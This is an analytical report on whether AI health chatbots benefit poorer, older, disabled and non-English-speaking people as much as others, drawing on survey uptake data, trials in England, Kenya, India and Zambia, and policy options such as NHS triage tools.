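Suppose an assistant gives the average upper-income user 1 unit of benefit. Since 48 per cent of upper-income adults are users, the average gain across all upper-income adults is 0.48 units. Only 28 per cent of lower-income adults are users, so they must gain an average of about 1.7 units each (0.48 ÷ 0.28) for the two groups to gain equally. If lower-income adults also have twice the need, a gain in proportion to need would be 0.96 units per adult, or about 3.4 units per user (0.96 ÷ 0.28).

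The table repeats the calculation for other groups of Americans. The last two columns show how many times as much users in the second group must gain as users in the first. Every row uses Pew's figures for health except the one for monthly use, which uses KFF's finding that about three in ten adults in every income group used AI for health each month.

| Groups compared | Uptake in first group | Uptake in second group | For equal average gain | If the second group has twice the need |
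|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper and lower income | 48% | 28% | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| Upper and lower income, monthly use | About 30% | About 30% | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Graduates and people with high school or less | 44% | 23% | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| Under 30 and 65 or over | 44% | 17% | 2.6 | 5.2 |
| White and Hispanic | 29% | 39% | 0.7 | 1.5 |

Whether a ratio of 1.7 is plausible depends on how many poorer users cannot get care elsewhere. Gallup found that 32 per cent of users in the poorest households could not pay for a doctor, compared with 2 per cent in the richest. Suppose an assistant is worth 1 unit to a user who can pay and *k* units to one who cannot. The average poorer user then gains 0.68 + 0.32*k*, and the average richer user gains 0.98 + 0.02*k*. The first is 1.7 times the second when *k* is about 3.5.

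So the groups gain equally if an assistant is worth three and a half times as much to someone who cannot afford a doctor as to someone who can. That seems quite possible when the alternative is no advice at all. For the group with twice the need to gain twice as much, *k* would have to be nearly 11, which is much harder to believe, especially as people who can't pay for a doctor also struggle to follow advice to see one.

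### Which numbers matter most

In the formula, a 10 per cent rise in uptake has the same effect as a 10 per cent rise in gain per user, but the two are not known equally well. Surveys put the ratio of uptake among richer Americans to uptake among poorer ones at 1.0 to 1.7, and it should fall as chatbots spread. The need ratio is less certain. With Pew's uptake figures, a need ratio of 1.5 lowers the required gain to 2.6 times, and a need ratio of 2.5 raises it to 4.3 times.

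Gain per user is the least certain of the three, and it can be negative. Suppose an assistant helps most poorer users by 3 units each but harms one in twenty by 20 units, perhaps because its advice leads them to skip urgent care. The average gain is then 0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 20, or 1.85 units, just above the 1.7 needed for equality. If it harms one in ten, the average drops to 0.7 units and poorer adults fall well behind, but surveys of uptake would not distinguish the two cases.

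If AI health assistants barely helped their users, the gap in uptake would be harmless. In Bean's trial, people with a chatbot chose the next step no better than people with a search engine. If that held for everyone, people who never opened a chatbot would have lost nothing. As assistants improve, people who go without one miss out on more. Doubling every user's gain leaves the required ratio at 1.7 but doubles the absolute gap between the groups.

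### Forecasts to 2030

The probabilities below are rough judgements. "Gain" means health benefit compared with what people would otherwise have done.

| Forecast for 2030 | Latest figure | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Upper-income Americans are less than 1.5 times as likely as lower-income ones to use chatbots for health | 1.7 times | 70% |
| The gap between them is under 15 points | 20 points | 35% |
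| Lower-income Americans gain at least as much on average as upper-income ones | Unmeasured | 50% |
| The same is true in rich countries where seeing a GP is free | Unmeasured | 35% |
| In most rich countries, gains are in proportion to need | Unmeasured | 15% |
| Americans under 30 are still over 20 points ahead of those aged 65 and over in health use | 27 points | 80% |
| Leading assistants answer health questions about as well in other major languages as in English | Behind in past tests | 75% |
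| They do so in languages with few speakers | Behind in past tests | 20% |
| People with physical or sensory disabilities use assistants at least as much as others their age | Unpublished | 60% |
| People with dementia or a learning disability use them less than others their age | Unpublished | 90% |
| The gap in use between rich and poorer countries is wider than now, in points | 12.6 points | 80% |
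| People in poorer countries gain at least as much on average as those in rich ones | Unmeasured | 35% |

### Income

The relative gap in use between richer and poorer adults will probably shrink sooner than the absolute one. The odds that an upper-income American uses a chatbot for health are about 2.4 times those for a lower-income American. If that ratio held while use spread, the absolute gap would peak at about 21 points, when 39 per cent of lower-income adults were users, and would still be 18 points when 60 per cent were. For the gap to fall below 15 points, poorer adults' odds of use would have to catch up with those of richer adults, as women's did with men's.

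If uptake reached 70 per cent among richer adults and 50 per cent among poorer ones, poorer users would need to gain only 1.4 times as much as richer users, on average, for the two groups to benefit equally. That would require a *k* of about 2.4. This is why the chance of equal benefit in the United States is as high as one in two. The chance is lower in countries where seeing a GP is free, because fewer people there have a chatbot as their only source of advice.

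The gap in those countries may be just as wide. Across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, the gaps in use of generative AI for any purpose were about 21 points by both income and education in 2025 (OECD, 2026). People in the richest households were the main users in 22 EU countries, but in Belgium and Slovakia those in the poorest were (Euronews, 2026). Students may explain some of these two exceptions, since many have low incomes and they are the heaviest users everywhere in the EU.

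Tighter limits on free versions would make the income forecasts more pessimistic, while an assistant built into the messaging apps people already use would make them more optimistic. A large loss of insurance cover would raise the gain per user among poorer Americans, but only because their alternatives would be worse.

Pew's next breakdown by income should give the first sign, along with its figure for chatbot use of any kind, since income gaps in health use mostly follow from gaps in overall use. Eurostat plans to update its figures for Europe in April 2027. The most useful early measure of benefit would be the share of users who got the care an assistant recommended, split by income or insurance. KFF already asks whether users followed up with a doctor and would only need to publish that split.

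### Age

The age gap will probably be the slowest to close. Across the OECD, 68 per cent of people aged 16 to 24 used generative AI in 2025, compared with 14 per cent of those aged 55 to 74, according to *AI adoption accelerates, but major gaps between businesses and generations* (Gibson, 2026). Most of the older group were already online, as their internet use had risen from 58 to 87 per cent in ten years. They more often gave lack of need (43 per cent) as a reason for not using AI than lack of skill (12 per cent) or awareness (9 per cent).

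Some people come across AI tools through work, but most older people no longer work. In the OECD's figures, 41.1 per cent of employed people used generative AI, compared with 12.5 per cent of retired and other inactive people.

Ageing will close part of the age gap in chatbot use even if nobody changes their habits. About a quarter of the Americans who will be 65 or over in 2030 are now in their early sixties. If they use chatbots at the same rate as everyone aged 50 to 64 (42 per cent), and the rate among today's older people stays at 23 per cent, about 28 per cent of over-65s would use chatbots in 2030. Any further increase would have to come from new users.

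Older people appear to be starting to catch up in using chatbots. *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, an analysis of visits to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, attributes much of the recent growth to older users. The under-35s' share of visitors is slowly falling, though it was still more than half in 2026. Older Americans who use chatbots also seem just as ready as the young to ask about health. By the same division used for income, about 74 per cent of chatbot users aged 65 and over do so, compared with 67 per cent of those under 30.

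The forecast would be too pessimistic if older people started using assistants by voice, or if doctors began recommending them. Doctors' encouragement seems to have raised the use of patient portals. If Pew finds that more than 35 per cent of over-65s use chatbots by 2028, the gap is closing faster than expected.

### Language

The quality gap should mostly disappear for people who speak a widely written language, because developers have text to train on and customers to win. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* attributes part of the faster uptake in Asia early in the year, where uptake rose most in South Korea, Thailand and Japan, to models getting better at Asian languages. Microsoft sells such tools and did not test its explanation with an experiment, but the timing is consistent with it.

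Speakers of smaller languages have much less reason for optimism. Ahmed and Othman, in *The AI Health Arms Race*, criticise the big companies' health products for supporting mainly English and reflecting Western clinical practice. A company gains little by fixing this for a language with few speakers, most of them poor. Governments could improve these speakers' prospects by paying for the work or making it a condition of sale.

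The earliest evidence will come from health tests that report accuracy for each language. Uptake surveys are less helpful because Pew does not report separate results for Hispanic adults who speak little English and surveys only Asian Americans who speak English. The American data therefore show almost nothing about the people most at risk of a language gap.

### Disability

Disabled people are too varied a group for one forecast. A deaf person can type to a chatbot instead of phoning a surgery, and someone who finds travel painful can ask a question from bed. In England, people with physical long-term conditions already use online GP services more than most, which is the main reason to expect them to benefit from AI health assistants. But a person with dementia may be unable to describe their symptoms or remember the reply, and the NHS App did less well at practices with more dementia patients.

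These two forecasts have the least evidence behind them, because Pew's breakdown of chatbot use for health does not cover disability. A raw comparison between disabled people and others would also mislead, since disabled people are older and poorer on average and would use chatbots less for those reasons alone. England's GP Patient Survey, which researchers already use to compare disabled patients with others, could provide early evidence if it added a question about AI.

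People with dementia or a learning disability would be likely to gain more if assistants let a carer set up the conversation and see the advice. The main danger for people with physical disabilities is that practices will treat assistants as a reason to close the telephone lines and front desks that some of these patients still need.

### Rich and poorer countries

Microsoft estimates the share of working-age people who use generative AI for any purpose in the Global North and the Global South, roughly the richer and poorer countries. The first row below comes from Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026), the second from its account of early 2026, and the last from a Chinese-language news report, 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

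| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 points | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 points | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 points | 1.78 |

The gap between the North and the South is still growing in percentage points, but the ratio between their rates of use has levelled off. If both groups kept adding users at last quarter's pace, about 50 per cent of the North and 29 per cent of the South would be using generative AI by mid-2030, a gap of 21 points and a ratio of 1.7. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) puts the United States at 31.3 per cent, far below Pew's 49 per cent of adults. Microsoft's measure seems stricter than a survey, so the trend is more reliable than the levels.

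The causes are slow to change. Microsoft's researchers blame unequal access to the internet, digital skills and electricity, according to Malay Mail (2026). The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* lists much the same obstacles and suggests that developing countries can gain most from cheap "small AI", built for particular tasks and adapted to local languages. According to Roy's *AI could help developing countries reduce inequality*, the Bank forecasts that AI could reduce inequality in those countries if the basics are in place.

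At today's uptake, the average user in the South would have to gain nearly 1.8 times as much as the average user in the North for the two populations to gain equally per person. Someone a day's journey from a clinic might easily gain that much, but the typical user in the South is more likely to be a city graduate with a clinic nearby.

The product itself may also work less well in poorer countries, partly because it can rarely link to medical records outside the United States. Ahmed and Othman cite a study in which AI clinical models lost much of their accuracy when researchers moved them from hospitals in rich countries to ones in Vietnam. Those models were trained on patient data, though, and what they learned may transfer less well than a chatbot's general medical knowledge.

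If the ratio in Microsoft's quarterly figures fell below 1.6, that would be an early sign that poorer countries were catching up faster than forecast. Rising use in the poorest rural areas of those countries would be a better sign, but national averages cannot show it.

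## Which designs reach people with the greatest need?

The tools with the best record among people who usually miss out on care reach them through a health service, often while they are already at a clinic or on its website, and pass them on to a human when necessary. In trials, such tools changed behavior, such as how many check-ups people attended, but the trials that counted deaths or failed treatments found no clear improvement. Most of the tools were much simpler than ChatGPT, so their results are only a rough guide to what a modern assistant could do.

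### A chatbot that refers people for therapy

People in England with anxiety or depression can refer themselves to NHS Talking Therapies, which provides free psychological treatment. On some local services' websites, a chatbot called Limbic Access offers to take the referral. It asks for the person's details, gives them standard symptom questionnaires and adds the answers to their record, so a clinician has them before the first assessment. It does not provide treatment or decide who gets it.

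In a 2024 paper in *Nature Medicine*, Habicht and colleagues compared 14 services that had introduced the chatbot with 14 that had not. They used national NHS data on about 129,400 patients and counted referrals in the three months before and after each launch. The comparison services took referrals through an ordinary web form and had similar numbers of referrals, recovery rates and waiting times. The table shows how referrals changed, using figures from The Mental Elf's review of the paper, *Are chatbots the answer to minimising inequalities in treatment access?*

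| Patients | Services with the chatbot | Comparison services |
|---|---|---|
| All | 30,690 to 36,070 (+17.5%) | 30,425 to 32,240 (+6%) |
| Asian | +39% | +8% |
| Black | +40% | +4% |
| Non-binary | +179% | −5% |

Habicht and colleagues report an overall rise of 15 per cent, which is the increase divided by the later total instead of the earlier one. If referrals at the chatbot services had grown only as fast as those at the other services, they would have reached about 32,500. The chatbot may therefore account for about 3,500 extra referrals in three months, or about 250 per service.

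Referrals here grew fastest among minorities, although new services usually reach advantaged groups first. Users' comments suggest some reasons. People from gender minorities more often mentioned that no human was involved, and Asian and Black users more often wrote that the process had made them realise they needed treatment. But the comments averaged only 51 characters, and they came from people who had finished their referral, so they cannot show why others gave up.

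Five of the paper's six authors worked for Limbic, the company that makes the chatbot, and held shares in it. The sixth was a paid consultant to the company. The referral counts came from public NHS statistics, which makes them harder to slant, but the authors chose the comparison services and the periods. Services were not randomly assigned to use the chatbot, and those that adopted it early may have been trying harder to reach minorities in other ways.

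A rise in referrals does not show that more people got better. *Recovery, completion and further referral after Improving Access to Psychological Therapies* (Burke, Bachmann and colleagues, 2025) analysed 121,548 records from Norfolk and Waveney and found that people in deprived areas were less likely to complete treatment or recover. *Characterising inequalities in accessing primary care psychological therapies services* found that people with dementia were less likely than others to get an assessment or start therapy after a referral. Habicht and colleagues analysed gender, sexuality and ethnicity, so their results do not show whether the chatbot helped people in poor areas.

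Treatment places are also limited. About 670,000 people a year have a course of treatment, roughly 13 per cent of those with anxiety or depression, according to the *Committee discussion* from NICE, which advises the NHS on treatments and technologies. If the number of places stays the same, extra referrals can only change who gets a place or lengthen the queue. Habicht and colleagues found no effect on waiting times over three months, but that is a short time for a queue to build up.

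NICE's *Digital front door technologies to gather service user information* (July 2025) allowed the NHS to use Limbic Access and a similar tool, Wysa Digital Referral Assistant, on condition that services collect more evidence. NICE's committee noted that most existing evidence came from the companies or from authors linked to them. It wants studies that compare patients who used the chatbots with patients who came by other routes.

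The tool would need to improve health only slightly to be worth its price. Limbic charges between £4.20 and £6.59 per referral, according to NICE's *Information about the technologies*. NICE's assessors calculated that an average gain of 0.0003 quality-adjusted life years, equivalent to about two and a half hours in full health, would justify the licence fee even if the chatbot saved no staff time.

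### Text messages for pregnant women and new mothers

Some of the best trials of tools for poorer patients come from maternity care in Kenya. PROMPTS, a free service developed by the non-profit Jacaranda Health, sends women reminders and advice suited to their stage of pregnancy. It works on basic phones, and women can text questions back. Software sorts questions by subject and urgency, answers about 86 per cent automatically and passes the rest to trained staff, who are on duty day and night.

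In *Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women*, Vatsa, Chang and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 40 health facilities to offer PROMPTS or to carry on as usual. They followed 6,139 women, only 27 per cent of whom could easily have found 2,000 shillings (just under $20) if someone in their household needed treatment. "Unclear" in the table marks differences that chance could explain.

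| What women reported | Usual care | PROMPTS offered |
|---|---|---|
| Received pregnancy advice by text | 9% | 85% |
| Had at least four antenatal visits | 78% | 82% |
| Had the recommended postnatal visits | 41% | 48% |
| Had a physical examination at a postnatal visit | 54% | 61% |
| Sought care for a danger sign in pregnancy | 54% | 56% (unclear) |
| Sought care for their own danger sign after birth | 14% | 16% |
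| Sought care for a newborn's danger sign | 22% | 23% (unclear) |

With PROMPTS, about one more woman in 14 had the recommended postnatal visits. Jacaranda Health puts the program's cost at 74 cents per woman, which works out to roughly $10 for each additional woman who had those visits. But PROMPTS did much less to get women to seek help for danger signs such as bleeding or a fever, which was one of its main purposes.

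Even the modest gains are somewhat uncertain. Before the researchers adjusted for differences between the women and between the facilities, only the improvements in knowledge and newborn care were clear. The women reported the outcomes themselves, and the trial was too small to detect an effect on illness or death. The main results are averages, so they do not show whether the poorest women gained as much as the others.

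Another Kenyan trial, Mobile WACh NEO, did count deaths. Women could text nurses, who replied during working hours. The trial found no significant difference in newborn deaths or other outcomes between women with and without the service (Peng, Wetzler and colleagues, 2025, *Associations between text communication engagement and maternal-neonatal outcomes*).

The service may still have saved some lives. In southern and eastern Africa, about 24 in every 1,000 newborns die, so we would expect about 60 newborn deaths among the 2,500 women in the texting group. With a comparison group of the same size, the service would have had to prevent about 20 of those deaths for the result to stand out from chance, so a trial of that size could easily miss a smaller benefit.

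Peng and colleagues also examined who used the service. Women with more education sent more messages and women with little social support sent fewer, so some women who might have needed the service more used it less, even though it was free and staffed by a nurse. However, younger, unmarried and unemployed women also texted more, so the heavier users were not always the more advantaged women.

In India, hospitals introduced a similar service to families on maternity wards. *A mobile messaging service for families on postnatal knowledge and practices* (Johnston, Suri and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 hospitals that promoted it with 9 that gave families standard information. Six weeks after the birth, mothers from the 15 hospitals reported better health practices for themselves and their babies, according to Stanford's *Strengthening Maternal and Infant Care through GenAI Mobile Messaging*.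 Researchers from Noora Health, the organisation behind the service, took part in the study.

### Tools for health workers

AI can also reach patients through the person treating them, including patients who have no phone or cannot read. The best trial of this approach found little benefit. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who treat patients but are not doctors, to use electronic records with or without help from a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. The trial included 9,691 patients at 16 Kenyan clinics.

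Within 14 days, treatment had failed for 2.2 per cent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 per cent in the comparison group. After adjustment, the odds of failure with AI were 0.77 times those without it (uncertainty range 0.55 to 1.08), so the tool may have made no difference. The researchers found no sign of harm from the tool. Failure was rare in both groups, which left little room for improvement.

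Better answers from health workers do not guarantee better health either. In *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers' Responses to Patient Inquiries*, by Moosa, Malumi and colleagues, 36 Nigerian doctors, nurses and community health workers answered patients' questions with and without ChatGPT. Clinicians and patients rated the answers written with ChatGPT as more accurate, complete and empathetic. The study did not track what happened to any patients afterward.

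Two other trials involve health workers in remote or poor places. PATH's *New trial in Nigeria evaluates voice-based hotline* (2025) describes a toll-free line that community health workers can call to ask a language model questions aloud. *Digital communication between mothers and community health workers to support neonatal health* describes the plan for a Kenyan trial in which mothers text their local health worker. The trial covers 7,200 pregnant women, about three times as many as the texting group in Mobile WACh NEO, and compares newborn deaths.

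### Default enrolment and help with signing up

Of all the features in these trials, a personal invitation has the clearest effect on uptake. At the Kenyan facilities that offered PROMPTS, research staff invited each woman in person during antenatal care, and 85 per cent reported getting messages. At the other facilities, women had to find out about the service themselves, and 9 per cent did. But every woman in the trial already attended a clinic and could use a phone, so the invitation did not reach the most isolated women.

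A familiar person in the community may help too. A Nigerian chatbot that answered questions about vaccines had an engagement rate of nearly 40 per cent in Yobe state, far higher than elsewhere, according to TheCable's *WhatsApp chatbot helping Nigerian families cut through layers of vaccine misinformation*. The charity CARE already worked with health workers and community leaders in Yobe. States differ in many ways, so this is weaker evidence than a trial.

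Clinicians' encouragement is associated with higher overall use of patient portals, but the evidence doesn't show that it narrows gaps in use. If encouragement raised everyone's rate of use by 20 percentage points, the gap between rich and poor would stay the same. The gap would narrow only if encouragement went mainly to people with lower use or worked better for them.

Encouraging people more evenly would probably narrow the gaps a little, because unequal offers and encouragement seem to explain part of them. The NHS App's deprivation gap arises mostly at registration, so helping people sign up should do more to close it than reminding people who already have accounts.

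Default enrolment would mean giving people an account unless they refused one. PROMPTS did not do this, but its design shows that default enrolment could work if the service sends messages without being asked. About a quarter of the women enrolled in PROMPTS never actively engage with it, but they still receive its reminders, whereas an assistant that waited for a question would have given them nothing.

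Automatic messages also carry a risk for people who share a phone, as about one in ten women in the PROMPTS trial did. A text about a pregnancy or an HIV test could be dangerous if a violent partner saw it. Asking for permission at the clinic takes a minute and, judging by the 85 per cent, reduces uptake only slightly.

### Voice, language and wording

Telephone appointments reached many people whom video did not, and a voice assistant could do the same. In Zambia, the company Viamo runs a service called Ask Viamo Anything, which lets callers on the MTN network use ChatGPT from a basic phone. They dial a short number and ask a question aloud. Software turns the question into text for ChatGPT, and the caller hears the answer and can ask more.

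About 36,000 people, 59 per cent of them women, used the voice service between May 2023 and January 2025, according to *Voice-First Generative AI for Impact* (Deshpande, 2025), a case study for the mobile industry body GSMA. They asked about 614,000 questions, an average of 17 each. In a sample of 730 questions, 23 per cent were about health, and many of those were about sex and sexually transmitted infections. Interviewed users said they could ask things they would be embarrassed to ask another person. A quarter of the callers on an average day were from North-Western Province, which is mostly rural.

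However, 78 per cent of daily callers were under 25 and only 7 per cent were over 44. The service worked only in English, which about 2 per cent of Zambians speak as their first language. Its early users already called Viamo's information line often. Voice removes the need for a smartphone, mobile data and reading, but these figures suggest that voice alone does not reach older people or those without English. The caller figures come from the company, which did not measure callers' health.

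A voice service is harder to translate than a text one, because the software must understand and speak each language. Viamo has since started pilots in Urdu and French, but good speech software exists for only a few languages. PROMPTS lets women choose English or Swahili when they enrol. The service in the Indian trial works in eight languages across India, Bangladesh and Indonesia, but a team of 20 people handles about 10,000 messages a day. That is 500 each, or about one a minute in an eight-hour day, which is why Noora Health wants to use generative AI.

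Translation alone may not be enough. NICE's committee heard that a chatbot could misunderstand people who speak English as an additional language, and that translated content could be inappropriate for their culture. In both cases, the chatbot might give a fluent answer that doesn't address the person's question.

Plain wording costs little to provide, and most of these services attempt it. Jacaranda Health tests its messages with mothers before sending them, and Viamo instructs ChatGPT to give short, simple answers. Because the trials tested whole services, nobody can tell how much the wording contributed. Plain wording also does not help people who cannot read. In the PROMPTS trial, 95 per cent of women could read English or Swahili easily, and *The Effect of mHealth on Exclusive Breastfeeding and Its Associated Factors*, an Ethiopian trial of phone messages, admitted only literate women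 who could use a mobile phone.

### Asking questions before answering

People often do not know what to tell an assistant, and the Google trial showed that an assistant that leads the conversation can prepare them better for an appointment. Many of Viamo's first users asked nothing at all when they reached its new service, although they knew the phone line well. Callers asked more after the company added spoken examples of questions. Viamo later trained its assistants to ask about a caller's circumstances before giving advice.

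Limbic's chatbot leads the conversation throughout because its job is to fill in a referral. Habicht and colleagues ran a separate randomised experiment to test whether the AI mattered or just the chat format. They compared the chatbot with a web form and with an interactive chatbot that used no AI. Participants rated Limbic's version highest, but they were only imagining that they needed therapy, and patients' ratings have been a poor guide to quality in other studies.

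People who have had little contact with doctors may benefit from being asked the right questions, even before they get any advice. That would explain why Asian and Black users more often wrote that the referral had made them see they needed treatment. An assistant that only responds to questions cannot help someone in this way if they think exhaustion and poor sleep are just part of life.

### Accessibility for disabled people

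Small design faults can exclude disabled people from using an assistant. MedCity News' *AI Is Becoming the Front Door to Healthcare* describes a blind patient whose screen reader, which reads a page aloud, reaches buttons without labels, and a person with limited hand movement who cannot use a chatbot by keyboard. The writer works for AudioEye, which sells accessibility services, so he has an interest in describing the problem as large. Still, the faults he lists are easy to check for and not very expensive to fix during development.

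He recommends that developers test an assistant with screen readers, voice control and similar equipment while building it, and publish how well it works for disabled users. Health services could ask for those results before buying an assistant. These proposals are sensible, but he offers no trial showing how much they improve disabled people's care.

Technical fixes will not help everybody. NICE's committee heard that people with cognitive difficulties or low motivation may give up before they finish a referral, and that some people with severe physical disabilities need equipment that the chatbots do not always support. Some of these people may need a receptionist to take the referral by phone.

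### Booking and handover to a person

Advice is easier to follow when the assistant can arrange the next step. Limbic's chatbot adds a referral to the patient's record, and PROMPTS passes questions it cannot handle to staff. In Portugal, a button beside the symptom checker's advice led to booking options. All three did well on some measure of use or care, but none of the studies tested its tool with and without this feature, so they cannot show how much it contributed.

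A handover works only if somebody has time to answer. In Mobile WACh NEO, trained nurses replied to every woman's questions, but the programme still did not measurably reduce newborn deaths. This suggests that other things also limited newborn survival, perhaps transport, money or the quality of hospital care. Some women may also be unable to act on good advice alone. A pilot study in Uganda found that women largely depended on others for money, which limited their freedom to decide to seek care. The resulting programme, described in *An mHealth-based social support program to improve antenatal care engagement*, added social support to text and audio messages.

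An assistant can also block access to care by turning people away. Clinical experts told NICE that software should not screen people out of Talking Therapies before a clinician has assessed them, and both companies said their tools do not exclude anyone automatically. The committee concluded that the chatbots are unlikely to disadvantage anyone as long as services keep their other referral routes. *Digital health inequity in Australian primary care* (Sleaby, Furler and Sanci, 2026) similarly recommends that practices offer a non-digital alternative to any digital service they introduce. It cites an index that classes 20.6 per cent of Australians as digitally excluded or highly excluded.

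### How to test a design for fairness before launch

To test whether an AI health assistant is fair, developers should first decide which groups matter, such as people on low incomes, people over 75 or those with little English, and then recruit enough of them offline, for example at food banks and community clinics. This is hard to do. Of the 433 replies to NICE's own questionnaire, 74 per cent came from women and 82 per cent from people willing to use digital tools. *Chatbot-assisted self-assessment (CASA)*, a study that designed a sexual health chatbot with ethnic minority users, recruited in several ways but reported that it might still have had too few people with limited access to technology.

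Developers can then test the answers without involving patients by giving the assistant several versions of the same doctor-checked cases, as researchers did with ChatGPT Health. One version might be in tidy English, another full of spelling mistakes, a third in Bengali and a fourth from someone who mentions having no insurance. If the advice changes between versions, the assistant has a problem. Developers should count missed emergencies separately from false alarms, because the two can cancel out in an average.

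Such tests leave out the trouble people have describing their illness and acting on advice. The next step is a pilot with real users that records where each group drops out. Suppose a health service offers an assistant to 1,000 better-off and 1,000 worse-off patients who need care, and gets these results (the numbers are invented).

| Stage | Better-off | Worse-off |
|---|---|---|
| Offered the assistant | 1,000 | 1,000 |
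| Started a conversation | 600 | 400 |
| Finished it | 480 | 240 |
| Got the right advice | 384 | 180 |
| Got the care it advised | 307 | 90 |

Among patients who finished, 80 per cent of the better-off and 75 per cent of the worse-off got the right advice, but more than three times as many better-off patients ended up with the care they needed. Help with signing up that raised the worse-off group's starting rate to 60 per cent would increase the number of worse-off patients who got the care they needed from 90 to 135. Direct booking that raised the share who got the advised care from 50 to 80 per cent would increase it to 144. In this example, booking would help slightly more than sign-up support, and improving the AI's answers would help least.

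The pilot also needs a comparison group, because some of those patients would have found care anyway. A lottery to decide which practices get the assistant first would provide one and avoid the main weakness of the Habicht study.

Testing whether an assistant helps worse-off patients as much as better-off ones takes more people than testing whether it helps on average. Suppose half of patients get the care they need without the assistant. Detecting a rise of 10 percentage points takes about 800 people, split between those with the assistant and those without. Detecting that the rise is 10 points larger for better-off patients than for worse-off ones takes about 3,100, because researchers must measure the effect in each group and then compare the two. Assigning the assistant to whole practices instead of individual patients raises both numbers, since patients of the same practice tend to resemble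 each other. A small pilot that finds "no significant difference" between the groups is therefore weak evidence that they benefit equally.

Before they see the data, developers should decide what result would stop a launch. An assistant should not be launched for a group if it misses more of that group's emergencies than the care it replaces. The decision is harder when an assistant helps everyone but helps better-off people more. Holding it back would also deprive poorer patients of a benefit, so it is usually better to launch it with extra help for the group that gained least. The paired questions are easy enough to repeat every time the developer changes the underlying model.

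## Which policies would keep the gap from growing?

A government could launch an assistant for everyone and give extra help to whoever gains least from it. This follows an approach to public health that the epidemiologist Michael Marmot argued for in a 2010 review of health inequality in England, which is to offer a service to everyone and put in more effort where need is greater. It became known as proportionate universalism. The alternatives are to offer everyone the same service or to offer it only to disadvantaged people.

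### Everyone, the disadvantaged, or both?

A service for everyone is simple to run because nobody has to prove that they are poor, and people just above an income limit do not lose out. But people do not use a service equally just because it is offered to everyone. England offers the NHS App to all patients, yet practices in deprived areas have fewer log-ins.

Targeting directs money to the people who most need it, provided that officials can find them. *Commonly cited approaches to reducing health inequalities* (Campbell, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes problems with targeting by area. A scheme can stigmatise the neighbourhood it is meant to help, an area's average gives little indication of which residents are poor, and the better-off residents may gain most.

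Proportionate universalism tries to keep the advantages of both universal and targeted programmes. One parenting programme gives a book to all parents of children under two, then offers group sessions and practice at home to those who need more. Since every family gets something, accepting the extra help carries less stigma. The weakness, according to Campbell and colleagues, is that nobody has settled what "need" means. It could be disadvantage, a risk factor or current illness. If access to AI health assistants were ranked by illness, older people with a good doctor would often come first, while ranking by disadvantage would favour the young and uninsured.

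The case for the approach also rests more on reasoning than on results. The review *Theoretical and practical challenges of proportionate universalism* found that most of the schemes it covered aimed to reduce gaps in access or gaps between places, and did not directly tackle the gradient in health from the top of society to the bottom.

Suppose a population has 100,000 better-off people, 70 per cent of whom use an assistant, and 100,000 worse-off people, 50 per cent of whom do. Suppose also that the health service can afford to help 20,000 non-users get started.

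| Who gets the help | Better-off users | Worse-off users | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups equally | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Each group in proportion to its non-users | 77.5% | 62.5% | 15 points |
| Only the worse-off | 70% | 70% | 0 points |
| Meant for the worse-off, but 40% goes to the better-off | 78% | 62% | 16 points |

Perfect targeting closes the gap, but targeting that misses two times in five does slightly worse than sharing the help in proportion. It therefore makes sense to open the assistant to everyone and target only help from staff, which is the expensive part. Receptionists and nurses know which patients struggle, so they are probably better than a national formula at choosing who gets that help. *Towards health equity* (Carey, Crammond and De Leeuw, 2015) likewise bases its framework for proportionate universalism on subsidiarity, the principle that decisions belong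 at the most local level able to make them. The digital exclusion index published by NHS Providers could help divide money between large regions, but it cannot identify individual patients who have never opened the app.

### A free assistant from the health service

The NHS is already building an assistant for everyone, called My NHS GP, inside the NHS App. It asks patients about a problem, adapts its questions to their answers, and then directs them to a GP, a pharmacy, an emergency department or self-care, or passes their information to clinicians. In *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times*, NHS England promises the tool to more than 200,000 patients within a year and to all app users by April 2028. The first 200,000 will be in London, according to HTN's *NHS App AI triage tool pilot highlights benefits* (2026).

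A public tool is free for everyone, with no separate paid version. Unlike a general chatbot, it can also send the patient's request to a practice that has to respond.

So far the evidence comes from a single practice in rural Sussex with 23,000 patients. The number of people queuing on the phone fell by 29 per cent, and patients were as satisfied as before. Pulse's *NHS England to speed up rollout of app AI triage tool* reports that NHS England has not published how many patients used the tool, whether requests simply moved from the phone to the app, or whether the practice had less work overall. The shorter phone queue is the most promising result for people who will never use the tool, but it would help them only if the practice did not have to take staff off the phones to deal with the extra online requests.

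Poorer patients seem less keen on getting AI advice through the app. The Health Foundation's *Attitudes to technology and AI in health care* (2026) reports a survey of 8,000 people in the UK. Of those in England, 49 per cent would be happy to use the app for AI advice on non-urgent problems. Among casual workers and people who depend on benefits, 35 per cent would be happy to and 36 per cent would not. If people acted on their answers, the average patient would be 1.4 times as likely to use the tool as people in that group. Most respondents answered online, so actual reluctance may be greater.

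NHS England gives no separate price for the tool, which it includes in a £10 billion programme of technology spending over three years.

### What happens when an online route becomes compulsory?

Since 1 October 2025, GP practices in England have had to keep their online consultation forms open from 8am to 6.30pm, Monday to Friday, at least for non-urgent requests. NHS England does not let practices limit the number of requests, and a practice that repeatedly switches its form off risks breaching its contract. Patients can still phone or walk in.

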